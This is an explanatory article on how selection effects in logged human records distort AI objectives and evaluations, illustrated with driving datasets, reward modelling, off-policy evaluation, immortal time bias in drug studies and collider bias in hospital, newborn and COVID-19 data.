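# Selection effects in logged human data used to learn and judge AI objectives

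## How human records become training data and yardsticks

Developers base the aims of many AI systems on logged human data, which are records of what people did, chose, rated or answered, collected before or outside the study that uses them. They train systems on some of these records and judge the systems against others. These collections are seldom complete. A selection effect is a difference between the kept records and all those a collector could have kept, caused by the rule or process that kept them.

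Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) describes the 100-Car Study, in which 241 people drove instrumented cars around Washington for about a year and covered roughly two million miles. The equipment recorded 8,295 incidents in which the driver had to evade something, 761 near-crashes that required a rapid, severe manoeuvre, and 82 crashes, counting even a bump against a kerb. About 99 of every 100 of these events ended without contact. Police reports covered only 15 of the 82 crashes, so a researcher relying on police files would have missed the other 67.

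More recent figures are more lopsided. *VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues, 2026) collected 735,000 harsh driving events from about 123,000 vehicles over 48 hours and confirmed 143 crashes, fewer than one in 5,000. The true number may be somewhat larger, because the researchers checked only the 1,000 events that their crash detectors had scored highest. A pothole can also set off the sensors. The ratio depends a good deal on which events are counted. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, on a larger American study, lists 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes from 5.5 million trip files.

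Those studies sought out crashes, but the datasets developers use to train driving systems contain almost none. According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), three of the most used (nuScenes, OpenDV and NAVSIM) consist almost entirely of collision-free driving, and *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) describes nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in the same way. Crashes are rare, nobody can safely stage many of them on public roads, and the drivers who make the recordings resolve most conflicts before they escalate. The dangerous situations that do get recorded nearly always end safely, so tailgating, for example, looks harmless in these data, and a model trained to predict how traffic scenes unfold tends to predict safe endings.

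### From records to an objective

An objective is what a system works towards. Researchers often write it as a reward, a number for how good an action is in a given situation. Developers derive objectives from human records in three main ways.

The simplest use of human records is imitation. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and human actions, and the developer trains a model to take the same action as the human in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, note that imitation does not require assuming that the human acted well. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes a neural network that learned to follow a lane from video of people driving. Developers train language models in a similar way when they fine-tune them on answers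 that people have written. Imitation leaves the objective implicit in the copied behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the objective explicit. The researcher looks for the reward that would explain the demonstrator's observed behaviour, usually assuming that the demonstrator was trying, with some noise, to maximise it. A system can then pursue the inferred reward in situations that no demonstration covered. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

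Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the reward of each action equals the logarithm of the probability that people choose it. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly, but in general it is not the one that people had. Two rewards can also fit the old records equally well and still predict different behaviour once the environment changes. To choose among them, a researcher must add assumptions. The only other basis for the choice is how often each action appears in the records, so a filter that changes those frequencies can change what the researcher infers that people want.

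For many tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, so developers use human ratings or comparisons to train reward models, which score an AI system's outputs. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes how developers collect these judgements. Annotators may choose between two answers, mark a five-point or eight-point scale that runs from one answer to the other, or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For training, developers commonly reduce the scales to a winner and a loser, and the winner may be a poor answer that was better than the alternative shown.

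The usual step from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out from a statistician's point of view. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 80 of them prefer A. The fitted scores then satisfy r(A) − r(B) = ln(80/20) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The comparisons determine only the difference, so scores of 1.39 and 0 fit as well as 11.39 and 10. Developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

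### Records as yardsticks

Human records are also used to measure finished AI systems. A human baseline is a record of how people perform on a task, used for comparison with AI performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends that people do the same tasks as the AI system under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools. It suggests testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of them that the system outperforms.

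The percentage of people a system beats depends on who stays in the sample. Suppose a system beats 50 of 100 people. If the weakest 20 drop out and their results are lost, the same system beats 30 of 80, and its score falls from 50% to 37.5%.

Off-policy evaluation measures a decision rule that nobody has yet put into use. It estimates how the new rule would perform from data produced by a different one, which is attractive where a live trial would be expensive or unethical. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, take the example of a streaming service that shows each visitor one prominent recommendation and wants to test a new recommender on its old logs. A basic estimator is

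estimated value = (1/N) × Σ [π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)] × R,

where N is the number of logged visits, x is the visitor and the circumstances, a is the item shown, π is the probability with which a rule shows that item, and R is 1 if the visitor plays it and 0 otherwise. If the old recommender showed a certain podcast to such visitors 20% of the time and the new one would show it 60% of the time, each logged play of it counts three times. The method fails for items that the new recommender would show and the old one never did.

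This weighting corrects for the old rule's effect on what was shown, but not for results that went missing afterwards. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* that, for a standard family of estimators, the estimate stays unbiased if the recorded facts fully explain which results are missing, but can be biased if a result's absence depends on the result itself.

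### Three filters, and who applies them

An outcome filter is a rule that keeps a record only if its result was good, or only if it was bad. Film ratings are an example, because people mostly rate films they like. In an example from Wang and colleagues, users rate only the films they enjoyed, so comedy and horror both get only high scores. A recommender that doesn't correct for the missing ratings then predicts that everybody likes the two genres equally.

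A survival filter keeps or labels a record only if the person or process was still active at a given time. For example, a gym that asks its members in December about the programme they began in January hears only from those who stayed. A completion filter keeps a record only if somebody finished the task, form, rating or study. A marathon's average time, for instance, includes only the runners who finished. These categories overlap, since a runner who gives up at the thirtieth kilometre is no longer active in the race and has not completed it.

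Some filtered-out cases leave a partial record. If the organisers of a race close the course after six hours while a runner is still on it, they know only that she would have taken more than six hours. This is called censoring, which means knowing only that an event had not happened by the time observation stopped. Deleting her record loses that information, and entering her time as six hours makes her look faster than she was.

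Who applies the filter matters mainly because it determines what can be recovered. An engineer who cleans a dataset follows a rule that can be written down, and may still have the discarded data. For example, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* kept only the stretches in which the driver was staying in a lane and discarded turns and lane changes. A person who gives up halfway through a questionnaire may leave a partial record but rarely a reason. Sometimes data is missing without anyone having decided to exclude it, as when a driver brakes in time and the logs therefore contain no crash.

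As Wang and colleagues point out, a researcher cannot tell from the observed records alone whether missingness depends on the missing values, and needs outside knowledge of how the data came about.

### Common causes and common effects

Epidemiologists use causal diagrams to keep track of such problems. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from cause to effect. Three variables are enough to show the two patterns that matter most here.

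A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate unless the analyst adjusts for it. Rain makes people drive slowly, and it also makes crashes more likely:

slow driving ← rain → crash

In records that mix wet and dry days, slow driving may be correlated with crashes even if slowing down prevents some of them. The remedy is to compare slow and fast driving separately for wet and dry days.

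A collider is a common effect of two variables:

close following → safe ending ← quick reactions

Logging only the risky moments that end safely can make following distance and reaction speed correlate even if neither affects the other. Imagine 400 risky moments, 100 for each combination of close or distant following with quick or slow reactions. Only 20 of the 100 moments with close following and slow reactions end safely, while all the others do. The log then holds 120 close followers, of whom 100 (83%) are quick, and 200 distant followers, of whom 100 (50%) are quick. Close followers are therefore more likely to be quick in the log, although the two traits were unrelated across the original 400 moments. The log also omits the 80 crashes among the original 200 close followers.

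Holding a confounder fixed removes a false correlation, but a collider should be left free to vary because holding it fixed creates one. This happens only if both variables affect the collider. If reaction speed had no effect on how these moments ended, keeping only the safe ones would not link reaction speed to following distance.

Immortal time is a period of follow-up in which the outcome cannot occur, because a subject must get through it without the outcome to be placed in their group. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) uses the example of whether winning a Nobel Prize lengthens life. A scientist must survive the years between publishing the discovery and receiving the prize to count as a winner, whereas a colleague with similar work can die at any point and still count as a non-winner. Winners would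 therefore appear to live longer even if the prize had no effect.

Time zero is the moment when eligibility, assignment to a group and the start of follow-up should coincide. In the Nobel comparison they do not, because follow-up starts at publication and scientists receive the label "winner" years later. Yang and colleagues attribute immortal time to this kind of misalignment. Survival acts as a confounder when it determines who gets a label, as it does here, and can act as a collider when it determines who enters the study, as in a study limited to scientists who reached 75.

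### Useful filters and harmful ones

Much filtering is deliberate and useful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people for a human baseline and excluded the four who failed simple attention checks unrelated to the task. Lambert expects buyers of comparison data to discard a larger share of the early batches, while the instructions to annotators are still changing. Dropping lane changes was reasonable for a network that only had to stay in its lane, though the remaining data would have been useless for learning when to change lanes. The engineers also filled a gap in the data by adding artificially shifted and rotated images, so that the network would learn to recover from a poor position.

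A single cleaning step can mix two kinds of exclusion. The human completion times in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) come from 286 successful attempts out of about 460, after a screening that removed both people who had used forbidden AI tools and people who had simply failed.

Anyone using a set of records therefore has to ask when a filter changes the inferred objective or the score, in which direction, and by how much. The answers depend on whose records are missing, as the earlier example of 100 people comparing A with B shows. If half of the 20 who preferred B quit before submitting, the fitted difference between the scores rises from ln 4 to ln 8, about 2.08. If half of the 80 who preferred A quit instead, it falls to ln 2, about 0.69. If half of each group quit, it stays at ln 4 but is based on 50 comparisons instead of 100.

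## Immortal time bias in drug studies and the trials that tested it

Immortal time bias has distorted many studies of medicines. In a few cases researchers have both reanalysed the records and run a large randomised trial. The fullest case concerns inhaled corticosteroids, anti-inflammatory drugs that work well against asthma. In the 1980s doctors also began to prescribe them for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a largely irreversible obstruction of the airways that includes emphysema. Nobody had yet tested the drugs in a randomised trial of COPD patients. The first seven trials found that they did not slow the loss of lung function, but studies of health-care databases reported 30 to 40% fewer deaths among patients who used them.

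### The Ontario patients

The first of these studies was Sin and Tu's *Inhaled corticosteroids and the risk of mortality and readmission in elderly patients* (2001), which followed 22,620 people in Ontario after a hospital stay for COPD. According to Suissa's *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (2012), the 11,481 patients who filled a prescription for an inhaled corticosteroid within 90 days of discharge counted as users, and the other 11,139 as non-users. Follow-up began at discharge and lasted up to a year. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, users died at 71% of the rate of non-users (hazard ratio 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.78), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Sin and Tu did not consider the result definitive and called for a large randomised trial.

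A patient who filled her first prescription on day 60 counted as a user from day 1, although she had taken nothing for two months. Had she died in that time, she would have counted as a non-user. A patient who died on day 10 counted as a non-user even if he would have filled a prescription on day 11. The users' follow-up therefore included time in which none of them could have died, while the non-users' deaths included every death before a first prescription.

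To show how much this could matter, Suissa rounded the Ontario figures and filled in what the original paper had not reported. In this example, each group has 12,000 patients followed for nine months on average, which makes 9,000 person-years per group (a person-year is one person followed for one year). Users fill their first prescription after 45 days on average, or about an eighth of a year, so 12,000 × 1/8 = 1,500 of their person-years come before they have the drug.

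| | Users: deaths / person-years | Rate per 100 | Non-users: deaths / person-years | Rate per 100 | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortal time counted as use | 1,000 / 9,000 | 11.1 | 1,400 / 9,000 | 15.6 | 0.71 |
| Immortal time counted as non-use | 1,000 / 7,500 | 13.3 | 1,400 / 10,500 | 13.3 | 1.00 |

Moving the 1,500 immortal person-years from users to non-users removes the whole benefit, even though every death stays in its original group. If each group has T person-years and I of the users' person-years are immortal, the correction multiplies the rate ratio by (T + I)/(T − I), which here is 10,500/7,500 = 1.4. The corrected ratio of exactly 1.00 partly depends on the assumed average delay of 45 days, which is the middle of the 90-day window. With an average delay of 20 days, the same arithmetic gives 0.83. The table shows that immortal time could have produced the Ontario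 result, but it doesn't prove that it did.

Real patient records from Saskatchewan provided better evidence. Suissa applied the Ontario method to 979 patients there who had been in hospital with COPD, with death or readmission as the outcome. The hazard ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.86). A time-dependent analysis, which counts each patient as a non-user until the first prescription and as a user afterwards, gave 1.00 (0.79 to 1.26). The apparent 31% reduction in hazard disappeared, although the interval is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

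Suissa also varied the window in which a prescription made someone count as a user. The Ontario method gave a ratio of 0.98 with a 15-day window and 0.51 with a 365-day window, while the time-dependent results stayed between 0.94 and 1.06. This pattern is stronger evidence of bias than any single corrected figure, because a longer window adds immortal time but can't make the drug work better.

### The TORCH trial

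The large trial that Sin and Tu had asked for appeared six years later. Calverley, Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *Salmeterol and Fluticasone Propionate and Survival in Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, cited the retrospective studies among their reasons for running it. At 444 centres in 42 countries, they randomly assigned patients to one of four inhalers for three years: the corticosteroid fluticasone, the long-acting airway-widening drug salmeterol, both together, or a placebo. In each group, between 34% and 44% of patients stopped the treatment early. The researchers still tracked them, and at three years knew whether 6,111 of the 6,112 patients in the main analysis were alive. Patients were counted in a group from the day they were assigned to it, so they didn't have to survive for any period to be included.

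In the fluticasone group, 16.0% of patients died, compared with 15.2% on placebo, 13.5% on salmeterol and 12.6% on the combination. Suissa gives the hazard ratio for fluticasone against placebo as 1.06 (0.89 to 1.27), a range that excludes Ontario's 0.71. The result for the combination is less clear, because its hazard ratio against placebo, 0.825 (0.681 to 1.002), narrowly missed statistical significance and is compatible with a reduction as large as Ontario's. A later analysis of the same trial separated the two ingredients and attributed a 17% reduction in mortality to salmeterol and none to the corticosteroid. Calverley and colleagues also found pneumonia in 18.3% of patients on fluticasone, compared with 12.3% on placebo.

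TORCH enrolled people aged 40 to 80 with fairly severe disease, whereas the Ontario patients were all over 65 and had just left hospital, so the trial was not an exact repeat of the Ontario study. The case for corticosteroids also rested on randomised trials. According to HealthDay's *Inhaled Corticosteroids Improve Survival in COPD*, Sin and colleagues pooled seven of them, with 5,085 patients, and found 25% lower mortality. Gartlehner and colleagues pooled 13 trials with more than 5,600 patients and found no effect on overall mortality, according to Patient Care Online. Chance or the choice of trials may explain the 25% reduction. Immortal time is an unlikely explanation, since randomisation sets the groups at the start.

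### Leaving time out, and sorting patients by rank

Analysts can also create the bias by discarding immortal time. Suissa gives the example of a British study by Kiri and colleagues whose title described its designs as "free of immortal time bias". They followed 4,398 patients after a hospital stay for COPD and identified 1,091 users by what doctors prescribed on the day of discharge, which was a sound definition of treatment. But of the 3,307 other patients, they kept only the 538 who received no inhaled corticosteroid during the following year and dropped the 2,769 who started later. They reported a hazard ratio of 0.69 for readmission or death.

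Dropping late starters from the comparison group raises the death rate among those who remain. Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital without the drug, and 100 of them will die within the year whether or not they take it. 80 of those 100 die before anyone prescribes it, while the other 20 and 700 of the 900 survivors receive it. An analyst who keeps only the "never users" counts 80 deaths among 280 people, a death rate of 29%, when the true rate for the whole group is 10%, so even a drug with no effect could appear to save lives.

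When Suissa put all 3,307 patients back into the comparison, the rate ratio became 1.48. The drug did not necessarily do harm, because doctors may have prescribed it at discharge to the patients who worried them most. Correcting for immortal time does not remove that bias.

In another British study, the analysts first picked out the 1,045 patients who had taken both a corticosteroid and a long-acting airway drug, then drew the comparison group of 3,620 from patients who had taken only other airway drugs. Mortality over three years appeared to be 52% lower with both drugs and 38% lower with the corticosteroid alone. But doctors usually treat COPD in steps, starting with the simpler drugs, so many of the 1,045 had earlier taken only the comparison drugs. The analysts left that time, during which none of these patients died, out of the comparison group's death rate, which made the rate too high.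 When Suissa reproduced this design in a different group of patients, the hazard ratio was 0.66. Including the missing time raised it to 0.94 (0.81 to 1.09).

A related error occurs in case-control studies, which compare the past of people who have a disease with that of people who do not. Siltari, Auvinen and Murtola (2021), in *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer*, describe a study of lung cancer and cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins. The study counted patients' statin use only up to their diagnosis but counted healthy controls' use over a longer period. The controls had more time to become users, so statins seemed to protect against cancer.

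### Why excluding immortal time can leave bias behind

Yang and colleagues argue that the basic problem is the difference between people who do and do not survive to receive a treatment, rather than a mistake in counting time. In their Nobel Prize example the diagram is

winning the prize ← survival to the award → later survival.

Starting the winners' follow-up on the day of the award, while still starting their colleagues' on the day of publication, removes the winners' guaranteed years but leaves both arrows in place. Suppose half of all eligible scientists are frail, and half of the frail ones but none of the others die in the ten years before the committee awards the prizes. Even if the committee then picks winners at random from the survivors, only a third of the winners will be frail. The study compares them with colleagues of whom half were frail when their follow-up began, so the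 prize still seems to lengthen life.

Another fix is to include only scientists who reached 75 and count survival from that birthday. If the prize has no effect on survival, this selection causes no bias. If the prize lengthens life, some winners reach 75 only because they won, so the winners in the study will on average be less healthy than the others, and the comparison will understate the benefit. Yang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in "landmark" analyses of drugs, in which the analyst picks a date, drops everyone who died before it and groups the rest by the treatment they had received by then.

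### A dispute over randomised data

Random assignment protects a comparison only while analysts keep the groups it created. The EUPHRATES trial in North America tested polymyxin B haemadsorption as a treatment for septic shock, a collapse of the circulation during infection. The treatment passes the patient's blood through a cartridge that binds endotoxin, a component of certain bacteria. It did not significantly reduce deaths within 28 days.

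Osawa, Goto and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted therapy using polymyxin B hemadsorption in patients with sepsis*, looked for patients whom the treatment might still help. They trained a causal forest, a machine-learning model that estimates how much each individual gains from a treatment, on the records of 1,911 Japanese patients. They used its estimates to derive a rule for treating patients whose blood clots poorly or contains a lot of lactate, a marker of severe shock. They tested the rule on 286 EUPHRATES patients, counting patients as treated only if they had received the standard two sessions, a day apart. Among the 214 who met the rule, 68% of the treated patients and 52% of the controls survived for 28 days.

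Uchida and Hayashi (2023), in *Suspected bias in selection criteria of target subpopulation and its validation*, objected that a patient had to survive until the second session to count as treated, while a control could die at any time. The published survival curve showed no deaths in the treated group until day 3. They also worried about the Japanese records, in which anyone who received the therapy during the first seven days of intensive care counted as treated. The resulting bias is largest among patients who are likely to die early, so a model trained on such records can identify the sickest patients as the ones who gain most, even if the treatment does nothing for them.

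In *Authors' reply to the comment from Uchida et al*, Osawa and Doi (2023) accepted that the Japanese records might be biased. They reran the trial comparison using only patients alive 54 hours after randomisation, by which time both sessions would have ended. The hazard ratio rose from 0.71 to 0.79 for all patients, and from 0.62 to 0.64 (0.41 to 0.99) for those who met the rule. Early deaths among the controls thus seem to account for little of the result in patients who met the rule.

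This landmark analysis, however, does not restore the randomised groups. EUPHRATES assigned 223 patients to the treatment and 226 to a sham version (Tomlinson, Al-Khafaji and colleagues, 2023, *Bayesian methods*). The disputed comparison used 132 and 154 of them, respectively, partly because some records were incomplete. Patients who were alive at 54 hours but had been too ill for a second session would be missing from the treated group, while similar patients could remain among the controls. Uchida and Hayashi had suggested comparing all patients by assigned treatment, but Osawa and Doi did not report that result.

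Tomlinson and colleagues faced a similar choice when they planned a follow-up trial, Tigris. The evidence for the subgroup of interest had come from patients who completed both sessions. They instead based their planning figures on everyone assigned in that subgroup at the American sites, where 36.7% of the treatment group and 47.2% of the controls had died.

The Tigris trial has since enrolled 157 patients. *Extracorporeal Blood Purification Techniques in Septic Shock* reports that 39% of those assigned to the treatment died within 28 days, compared with 45% of the others. Legrand, Neyra and colleagues (2026), who ran the trial, report in *Polymyxin B hemoadsorption in endotoxic septic shock* that the probability of some benefit was 95.3% when they combined the new data with the EUPHRATES subgroup, and about 80% without it. For deaths within 90 days, the probability was above 98% either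 way. The treatment may well help some patients, but Tigris chose its patients by endotoxin level and organ failure, so it did not test the rule derived from the Japanese records.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The dispute over hormone replacement therapy is harder to settle. A 1998 pooled analysis of observational studies, which Suissa cites, found a relative risk of coronary heart disease of 0.70 for women taking oestrogen alone and 0.66 for those taking oestrogen with progestin. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which had randomly assigned more than 16,000 postmenopausal women to the combined therapy or a placebo, reported a hazard ratio for coronary heart disease of 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63), suggesting that the therapy increased the risk.

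Suissa blames immortal time for much of the gap, and some of the studies certainly contained it. In one, researchers followed 1,098 women after coronary bypass surgery and counted 92 as hormone users, though 50 of them started hormones only during follow-up. If a woman had surgery in 1972 and began hormones in 1982, the study would have credited the therapy with her ten years of survival in between, even though she had to be alive in 1982 to start it. The study reported a 62% reduction in mortality among hormone users.

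Another of Suissa's examples is less convincing. In a study of 9,704 women aged 65 or over, mortality was 45% lower among long-term hormone users than among non-users, but only 5% lower among short-term users. Suissa argues that ten years of use guarantees ten years of survival. But follow-up averaged six years, so much of that use must have come before the study began, and the non-users also had to survive until then to be included.

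Suissa also did not analyse any of these hormone studies both ways, as he did with the Saskatchewan patients. Two of the four examples followed women who already had heart disease, and the other two measured stroke or death from any cause, so they provide little evidence of how much immortal time affected the pooled estimate for coronary disease.

Other explanations could also account for the gap. Women who took hormones may already have been healthier or better off. Many had taken them for years before a study enrolled them, and if hormones cause heart attacks soon after women start, the study would have missed the women most at risk. Yang and colleagues recommend excluding people with earlier exposure for this kind of reason. Some researchers have proposed that the effect depends on age, and that women who start near the menopause respond differently from those who start much later, as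 many in the trial did. In that case the cohorts and the trial could both be roughly right about different women. The trial of combined therapy also did not test the estimate for oestrogen alone.

### Why few cases have both a reanalysis and a trial

A reanalysis like the Saskatchewan one uses the same patients and changes one analytical decision, so any change in the result must come from that decision. The drug's effect remains uncertain, because patients who get the drug may still differ from those who don't. A trial can establish the effect in the people it enrols but doesn't explain why earlier studies got a different answer, which is why the dispute over hormones continued after the Women's Health Initiative. With corticosteroids, the faulty method reproduced the apparent benefit in new records, the corrected method removed it, and a trial then found no benefit from the corticosteroid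 alone.

Few drugs have had both the reanalysis and a trial. Siltari and colleagues point out that the reanalysis requires at least the date on which each person started treatment, which the Japanese sepsis records lacked. Trials need many willing patients and a great deal of money, and finding patients with rare conditions is laborious. The Tigris investigators screened 14,890 people to find 157 participants. Researchers also cannot randomize some exposures, such as winning a Nobel Prize.

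A good reanalysis also weakens the case for paying for a trial. Suissa thinks the large trials of corticosteroids and hormones would probably never have taken place if the early studies had handled time properly. When Suissa wrote in 2012, many trials of the diabetes drug metformin against cancer were already under way. A Scottish study in 2005 had reported 23% fewer cancers among metformin users, and a later pooled analysis found a 31% reduction in cancer cases or deaths. Two studies that classified exposure over time found no such protection, and in one of them the rate ratio for prostate cancer was 1.23 (0.99 to 1.52).

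## Collider bias in studies of hospital patients, newborns and volunteers

A study that handles time correctly can still be biased if its records contain the wrong people. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, explained how two unrelated diseases can appear linked in a hospital's records. Berkson's example, according to Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias*, was gallbladder disease and diabetes.

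Suppose diabetes and gallbladder disease each affect 10% of a town of 100,000 people, independently of each other. In a given year, each disease sends 20% of the people who have it to hospital, and 5% of everybody goes in for some other reason. If these causes act independently, a person with one of the diseases has a 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 24% chance of admission, and a person with both has a 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 39.2% chance.

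| | People in the town | Chance of admission | Patients in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 1,000 | 39.2% | 392 |
| Diabetes only | 9,000 | 24% | 2,160 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 9,000 | 24% | 2,160 |
| Neither | 81,000 | 5% | 4,050 |

In the town, 10% of people have gallbladder disease, whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, 15% of patients with diabetes have gallbladder disease, compared with 35% of those without diabetes. Patients without diabetes must be there for some other reason, and gallbladder disease is a common one. A researcher who saw only the hospital's files might conclude that diabetes protects against gallbladder disease.

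The usual measure here is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of one disease in people with and without the other, and equals 1 when the two are unrelated. Selection changes it by a simple rule:

odds ratio in hospital = odds ratio in the town × (s_both × s_neither) / (s_first only × s_second only),

where each s is a group's chance of admission. In this example the fraction is (0.392 × 0.05)/(0.24 × 0.24) = 0.34. It would be 1 if each disease multiplied the chance of admission by the same amount with or without the other. If having both diseases raised the chance by more than that, the false association would be positive. In the earlier example of 400 risky driving moments the fraction is 5, which is why close following and quick reactions went together in the log.

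### Berkson's argument in real records

For about thirty years nobody demonstrated the effect in real data. *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979) then described a test using household interviews with random samples of the general population. The odds ratio between respiratory disease and disease of the bones and joints was 1.06 among all 2,784 people, but 4.06 among the 257 who had been in hospital in the previous six months. Of the people with both conditions, 29% had been in hospital, compared with less than 10% in every other group.

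For another pair, fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the association fell instead, from 1.89 in the population to 0.37 among the hospital patients. These results show that the bias can occur in either direction, but they are poor estimates of its size because only five hospital patients had both conditions in the first comparison and only one did in the second.

The choice of comparison patients can matter just as much. Catalog of Bias describes two studies by Krumkamp and colleagues that tested whether malaria makes children more vulnerable to salmonella infection. Malaria seemed protective when the researchers compared children who had salmonella with uninfected children (odds ratio 0.4), but it seemed to be a risk factor when the comparison group was children with other bacterial infections (odds ratio 1.9).

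A seemingly careful rule for choosing comparison patients can also create collider bias. Ueland, Basnet and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*, studied tears of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder, in the records of an American medical centre. Because doctors often need a scan to diagnose a tear, a study might include only comparison patients whose scans showed no tear. With that rule, type 1 diabetes appeared to protect against tears (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.97), but without it, diabetes appeared to be a risk factor (1.78, 1.64 to 1.92).

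People usually have a shoulder scan because their shoulder hurts. In the comparison group with scans, 54% had an earlier shoulder injury, compared with 7% in the second group, which was chosen without regard to scans. If diabetes causes other shoulder trouble, requiring a scan brings too many people with diabetes into the comparison group. About 4% of the scanned group had type 1 diabetes, compared with 1% of the second group and roughly 1% of Americans. The figure of 1.78 may be too high, though, because doctors had fewer chances to record diabetes in the second group. Its patients had used the medical centre on about 11 days on average, compared with 28 to 42 days for the patients with tears.

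### The birth-weight paradox

The best-known case of a reversed association concerns newborns. Babies whose mothers smoke are more likely to die than other babies. But more than half a century ago, Yerushalmy found that among low-birth-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked died less often. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, the relationship reversed at about 3,000 grams, above which smokers' babies died more often. Later researchers found the same reversal when they compared twins with single babies, older with younger mothers, and women with and without high blood pressure.

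The collider explanation starts from the fact that low weight has several causes:

smoking → low birth weight ← birth defect → death

Smoking and birth defects can both lower birth weight, even if they are unrelated in the population as a whole. If a low-weight baby's mother did not smoke, something else must have made the baby small, such as a birth defect, and that may be much more dangerous. The outcome does not have to affect selection for this bias to occur. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) includes cases like this one, in which the exposure and a cause of the outcome both affect the variable used for selection.

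An invented example shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose there are 10,000 babies of smokers and 10,000 of non-smokers. In each group, 200 babies have a serious defect that always makes them small and kills 20% of them. Among the other babies, smoking raises the number of small ones from 400 to 1,000, and it raises the risk of death at any weight from 0.5% to 1%.

| | Non-smokers: deaths / births | Smokers: deaths / births |
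|---|---|---|
| Low weight, defect | 40 / 200 | 40 / 200 |
| Low weight, no defect | 2 / 400 | 10 / 1,000 |
| All low weight | 42 / 600 (7.0%) | 50 / 1,200 (4.2%) |
| Normal weight | 47 / 9,400 (0.5%) | 88 / 8,800 (1.0%) |
| All babies | 89 / 10,000 (0.9%) | 138 / 10,000 (1.4%) |

The smokers' small babies die less often than the non-smokers', although smoking helps none of these babies. This is because only a sixth of the smokers' small babies have a defect, compared with a third of the non-smokers'.

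The example works because the defect is so deadly. If it killed 2% of the affected babies instead of 20%, the death rates among small babies would be 1.0% for babies of non-smokers and 1.2% for babies of smokers, and there would be no paradox. This is why the size of the effect has been in dispute. According to the Society for Epidemiologic Research's *selection bias 2* (2017), epidemiologists had assumed that collider bias was fairly weak before a paper proposed it as the cause of this reversal. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* defends the explanation against criticism by Krieger and Davey Smith. It argues that unmeasured common causes of low weight and death bias the comparison in a direction that could produce the paradox. This establishes the direction of the bias, but whether it is large enough depends on how common and how deadly those unmeasured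 causes are.

Other researchers object to the usual method of dividing deaths at each stage of pregnancy by the number of babies born at that stage. They divide by all the fetuses still in the womb instead. Suppose that at 30 weeks, 100 babies are born from 1,000 high-risk pregnancies and 5 of them die, while 10 are born from 1,000 low-risk pregnancies and 1 dies. The death rate per birth is 5% in the high-risk group and 10% in the low-risk group, but per pregnancy it is 0.5% and 0.1%. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* attributes the crossing curves mainly to births happening earlier in high-risk groups, since many of those early babies are in reasonably good condition.

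This account fits the fact that the same crossing appears for twins, older mothers and high blood pressure, without needing a separate hidden cause for each. It partly agrees with the collider explanation, because in both the small or early babies of low-risk mothers are an unusually sick group. Neither explanation gives any reason to think smoking protects small babies.

### Who gets a test and who volunteers

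The COVID-19 pandemic produced many datasets in which people appeared only if they had a test, went to hospital or signed up for an app. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) give the example of health workers in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*. If early tests went only to health workers and to people sick enough for hospital, the only mild infections in the data would be among health workers. Health workers would then seem to get milder disease even if their work exposed them to more of the virus.

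The researchers examined UK Biobank, a British medical database of volunteers. At the time, 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had COVID-19 test data. Of 2,556 recorded characteristics, 811 were associated with being tested, including blood pressure, diet, air pollution and ancestry. Any of these could appear related to infection simply because it affected who got tested.

Results for ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, show how unstable such data can be. Users of a British symptom-tracking app who took these drugs were about twice as likely as other users to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19. The odds ratio had been above four in an earlier, smaller version of the same data. Among users who had been tested, the drugs looked mildly protective instead, though there was no clear evidence of any effect. Griffith and colleagues consider differences in selection the simplest explanation.

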